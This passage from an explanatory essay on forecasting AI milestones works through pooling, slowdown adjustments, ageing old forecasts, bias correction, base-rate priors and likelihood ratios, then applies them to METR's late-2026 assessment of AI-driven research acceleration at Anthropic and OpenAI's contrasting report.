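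Other pairs of milestones differ mainly by a delay. HLMI includes physical work, so it should normally come after LEAP's AGI. If the delay were exactly five years, the chance of HLMI by 2050 would equal the chance of LEAP's AGI by 2045. When the delay is uncertain, we can average over the possibilities. LEAP's answers imply very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If robots are equally likely to need no extra time or 11 more years, the chance of HLMI by 2050 is halfway between the two, or 30%. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042.

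This method doesn't work for HLMI and FAOL, which respondents put decades apart despite their similar definitions. Merging the two, as Adamczewski does, makes sense for someone who wants to know what machines will be able to do. If respondents gave HLMI a 15% chance by some year and FAOL a 3% chance, weighting the two equally would give 9%.

Metaculus's weak question is harder to use because either milestone could be reached without the other, so the forecaster needs two conditional probabilities. Suppose the weak milestone has a 55% chance of being reached by the end of 2028, and she gives her own milestone a 35% chance if the weak one is reached and a 15% chance if it isn't.

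0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × 15% = 26%

If the Metaculus forecast rose from 55% to 75%, her answer would rise by only four points, to 30%. So she shouldn't pay much attention to movements in that forecast.

A familiar measure can track something other than the event a forecaster cares about. Naam used data from inside two companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. An estimate based on benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which is 20 months if each takes four months and 34 months if each takes seven. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had been growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

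### Allowing for a slowdown

ESPAI's HLMI answers assume undisrupted science, so a forecaster who adopts them as plain probabilities has in effect given disruption no chance at all. That was hard to defend by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

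The law of total probability puts the missing cases back. If M is the milestone and S is a serious slowdown, then

P(M) = P(no S) × P(M if no S) + P(S) × P(M if S)

The 18% goes in the first half of the formula. For the second half, the forecaster can use the value of her curve at an earlier date. A two-week pause in training would hardly matter, but a slowdown that delayed progress by a year would leave AI at the end of 2028 about where it would otherwise have been at the end of 2027. If her curve gives 8% for the end of 2027, and she thinks a slowdown of this size has a 20% chance, the result is 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 8%, or **16%**.

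This calculation is still too simple if companies are most likely to slow down when AI is advancing fastest. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress. Without a slowdown, the milestone has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 4% chance otherwise, which averages 18%, as before. Now suppose companies slow down in half of the fast cases but only 7% of the others. The total chance of a slowdown is still 20%, but slowdowns happen mostly when the milestone is most likely. If each slowdown reduces the milestone's chance in the same proportion as before, the overall chance is about 14% instead of 16%.

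It is useful to publish the two conditional estimates as well as the combined one. Sarma and colleagues argue that a plain forecast gives decision-makers little idea of whether their own actions would change the outcome. A government considering a pause would learn more from "18% without a pause and 8% with one" than from "16%", provided the difference between the two numbers reflects the effect of pausing.

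### Ageing an old forecast

Any forecast made some time ago gives part of its probability to dates that have since passed. If the milestone hasn't arrived, that part has to go, and the rest has to be scaled up. With F for the cumulative curve and T for the target date,

new chance by T = (F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

A curve that gave 10% by now and 20% by 2031 therefore gives (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 11%, for 2031.

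When the combined curve is a plain average of several people's curves, the same formula also gives less weight to those who expected the milestone soonest. Suppose one expert gave 20% by now and 36% by 2031, and another gave 0% and 4%. Their averages are the 10% and 20% in the example. Updating each curve separately for the time that has passed gives 20% and 4%, which average 12%. Applying the formula to the averaged curve gives 11%, because it weights each expert by the probability they gave to the milestone not having happened by now, which was 80% for the first and 100% for the second.

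In the running example, suppose the curve behind the 16% gave a 3% chance of the milestone arriving before today. Ageing the estimate gives (0.16 − 0.03) / 0.97, or **13%**. Strictly, the forecaster should age each source before pooling. Today's market price needs no ageing, because traders already know the milestone hasn't arrived.

ESPAI needs more care than most sources because its latest answers, from December 2024, were 21 months old when they were published. Adamczewski points out that respondents count years from the day they answer. "Within 20 years" in that round therefore means by the end of 2044, even for someone reading it in late 2026.

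Respondents' 50% date for HLMI was 2042, about 17 and a half years after the survey. If the chance of arrival was the same every year, their answers implied about a 7% chance that HLMI would arrive before the answers were published. Because it did not, we remove that 7%. The median wait, now counted from publication, is again about 17 and a half years, so the date moves to 2044.

But this uses only one fact from those 21 months, that HLMI didn't arrive. It leaves out what AI systems did achieve, most strikingly in mathematics. Aging the curve alone moves the date later, although the evidence from the whole period probably justifies moving it earlier. Those achievements belong in a separate step, after the correction for past errors.

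### Correcting for past errors

If similar forecasts have usually predicted slower progress than occurred, the forecaster can adjust this one toward faster progress, and could base the size of the correction on the six benchmark forecasts compared by odds in the previous section. On average (geometric mean), those forecasts put the odds of solving a problem too low by a factor of 1.8.

That factor describes test scores, so she can't multiply the odds of her milestone by it, but she can convert it into a rate of progress. If the odds on a typical benchmark double every four months, they double three times in a year. Forecasters who were too low by a factor of 1.8 had expected only about 2.2 doublings, so progress was about 1.4 times as fast as they forecast.

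The end of 2028 is 25 months away. At 1.4 times the expected speed, AI would make 35 months of forecast progress in that time, so she should read the curve at October 2029 instead. If the probability there is 21%, a full correction would raise her estimate from 13% to 21%.

The main argument for adjusting the combined estimate is that past forecasts have repeatedly missed in the same direction, which is a reason to correct the next one.

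The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Without the MATH forecast, the factor falls from 1.8 to 1.4 and the speed from 1.4 to 1.2. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Not every forecast shows the bias, either. ESPAI's 2016 panel missed in both directions, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd writes that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes that made his earlier forecasts too slow, and that he was more accurate afterwards. Speeding up his newer forecasts would correct the same mistakes twice.

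A partial correction is a reasonable response to a few misses. One simple rule is to apply the fraction

m / (m + k)

where m is the number of independent surprises and k is the number that would persuade the forecaster to go halfway. The record holds perhaps three independent surprises. If k is also three, she applies half the correction, and if there had been ten she would apply 77% of it. Half of the way from 13% to 21% is **17%**. The choice of k is a judgement about how long such biases last, and nobody has enough data to measure it.

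Extremizing would move this estimate in the opposite direction, since the usual formula with a power of 1.5 would lower 13% to 5%. It assumes that forecasters lean in the right direction but not far enough, whereas the bias correction assumes that they lean in the wrong direction, so a forecaster who applies both adjustments needs a reason to accept each assumption.

### Blending in a base rate

All the sources so far rely on people who have seen recent AI systems, and the same excitement could distort all their forecasts. A base rate, or how often something happens in similar cases, gives an outside check. For a milestone that has never happened, the researcher Tom Davidson has proposed a "semi-informative" prior, which is based on little more than how long people have been trying to reach it.

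Let f be the chance of success in the first year of trying. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

If f is 1/100, the chance is 1% in the first year and 1/110, or about 0.9%, after ten failures. Each failure lowers the chance a little because it suggests that the problem is hard. If f is 1/2, the formula becomes 1 / (n + 2), a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out for events when all we know is how often they have failed to happen.

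The chance of success within the next m years is m / (n + 1/f + m − 1). Suppose serious attempts to build human-level AI began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. That gives 70 failed years by the end of 2026. If f is 1/100, the chance of success in 2027 or 2028 is 2 / (70 + 100 + 1), or 1.2%.

Different choices of f and of the starting year give these results for the same two years.

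| First-year chance f | Starting in 1956 | Starting in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| 1/100 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1/1000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The choice of f makes the most difference, and any particular value is hard to justify. One could base it on how often ambitious research programmes have reached their main goal, but that requires deciding which programmes resemble AI. Flight and nuclear power would suggest a high f, and the programmes that never succeeded, which would lower it, are easy to leave out because fewer people remember them.

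The starting year matters little when f is small but a great deal when f is large. One could start in 2012, around when modern neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, because earlier failures are weak evidence about current methods. One could equally start in the 1940s, with the first electronic computers.

Counting each year as one attempt is also questionable, because it gives 1965, when a few dozen people worked on AI with very little computing power, the same weight as 2026. If each tenfold increase in computing power counted as one attempt instead, recent years would contain many more attempts than early ones, and the estimated chance of reaching the milestone in the next two years would be higher.

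The strongest objection to Davidson's prior is that it ignores everything AI can already do. It would still be 1.2% if the best program lost at chess. The prior is meant as a starting point before looking at such evidence, and there is now a lot of evidence, so the forecaster gives the prior only a tenth of the weight. The weighted average is 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 1.2%, or **15%**. Pooling by odds with the same weights would give 13%.

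### Adding new evidence

The last step is to multiply the odds by a factor that reflects the news, as with the Mythos result in the first section. This factor is called the likelihood ratio, and choosing it is the hard part.

A report that something has happened should change a forecaster's odds less than certain knowledge that it happened. Suppose the report is that AI has doubled the speed of AI research. The forecaster thinks a real doubling has a 50% chance if her milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 and a 5% chance if it won't. Certain knowledge of a doubling would multiply her odds by ten, but she has only the report. She thinks there was a 90% chance of such a report if the doubling was real and a 15% chance if it wasn't.

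- If the milestone will arrive on time, the chance of such a report is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.15, or 52.5%.
- If it won't, the chance is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%.

The ratio is 2.8, which she rounds to three. The evidence loses most of its strength because false alarms are possible and, in her view, real doublings are rare.

She also has to check whether her sources already reflect the news. Suppose she took the market price the day after the report, and the other two forecasts predate the report. Only those two of her three equally weighted sources still need the factor of three. Because she pooled the sources by odds, the factor for the pool is 3^(2/3), or about 2.1. Her odds rise from 15:85 to about 37:100, or 27%. Applying the full factor would have given 35% and counted the news twice in the market's share.

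A forecaster can also check how the market reacted to the news. If the price rose from 30 to 40 cents, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6. If she thinks the report justifies a factor of three, she can multiply the market's odds by the remaining 1.9 as well, but she is then assuming that she understands the report better than the traders do.

A forecaster should change her estimate less for news she expected than for news that surprised her. If her estimate is 15%, and she sees a 40% chance of a report that would raise it to 27%, then the absence of that report should lower it to 7%, because 0.4 × 27% + 0.6 × 7% = 15%. If she would raise her estimate for good news but not lower it when the news doesn't come, her starting estimate was wrong. As a precaution, she can decide beforehand what would change her forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI completing software projects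 of several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Every step so far has needed a judgement, and their effects accumulate. The next table compares the running example with two other forecasters who start from the same 24% but make different choices that would also be defensible.

| After this step | Cautious | Running example | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 24% | 24% | 24% |
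| Matching the event | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Allowing for a slowdown | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| Ageing | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Correcting for past errors | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| Blending in a base rate | 7% | 15% | 31% |
| Adding the news | 10% | 27% | 57% |

The cautious forecaster expects more delay before a sale, thinks a slowdown is more likely and more damaging, makes no correction for past errors, gives the base rate a fifth of the weight, and multiplies the odds by only 1.5 for the news. The bold forecaster makes the full correction for past errors, ignores the base rate, and multiplies the odds by three. Their answers differ by 47 percentage points, although they agreed on the survey results and market prices. Most of the gap comes from how they adjust for the news and for past errors.

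### The November 2026 revision

In autumn 2026, new evidence overrode a carefully built starting estimate within a week. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

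METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

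Five days later the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human ones without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi quotes Eli Lifland's earlier median as about 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

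We can estimate how much the evidence moved Lifland. If the chance of arrival was the same every month on his old curve, the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 was about 20%. Moving from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, and "likely" suggests more than 50%. METR's report was the largest reason for the change but not the only one, so the report alone may have multiplied the odds by less.

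The team took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up matched METR's estimate, and looking at when the superhuman researcher arrived in them. This method applies Bayes' rule by counting simulations, and it is correct if the model is right.

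A result to which the model assigned such a low probability is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought that a better model would have given this speed-up a 30% chance. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model falls to about 55%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what went wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions. They also used several simpler methods.

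| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Old model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

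The filtered date becomes later if the simulated futures must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. The other methods mostly agree on 2027, but several of them depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

Zvi made only minor changes to his forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he explains that people inside the companies had already been saying progress was accelerating. Anthropic had also published some of the evidence. Six weeks earlier, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document released with Opus 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions a figure of 1.7 in the document for Haiku 5.5. A forecaster who had already allowed for a factor of 1.7 learned mainly that it was now 1.9 and that outsiders had looked at the data. Zvi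 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Outsiders may not be able to check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a plausible reason, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress would appeal to investors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

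METR itself says the doubling might be overstated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, an estimate by Anthropic's staff that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. The staff answered those informal polls quickly, and one person's extra output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

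The cause is also disputed. METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. These claims are partly compatible, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The speed-up will last only as long as spending keeps growing if money is the main cause, but if AI is the main cause, each better model could speed up work on the next.

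The best evidence against a large update came from OpenAI on 18 November. If AI assistance could double the pace of research, a similar speedup should appear at OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on AI. In October the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows no doubling. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is 17% faster, although the two figures cover different periods and models. Staff also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

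In the running example, suppose the forecaster thinks OpenAI's result is half as likely if her milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 as if it won't. Halving her odds takes her from 27% back to 16%. The second report nearly cancels the effect of the first, so someone who read only one of them in November would have ended up with a very different estimate from someone who read both.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and colleagues call for one in the same post. If "likely" means a 60% chance without a slowdown, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would cut the 60% to 15%, the overall probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is about 49%. In this example, news reports that omit the condition make the event sound more likely than not when its overall probability is slightly under half.

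McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its research is going. A forecaster who has already updated on METR's report should update further only on new information in that analysis, since METR worked from Anthropic's data.
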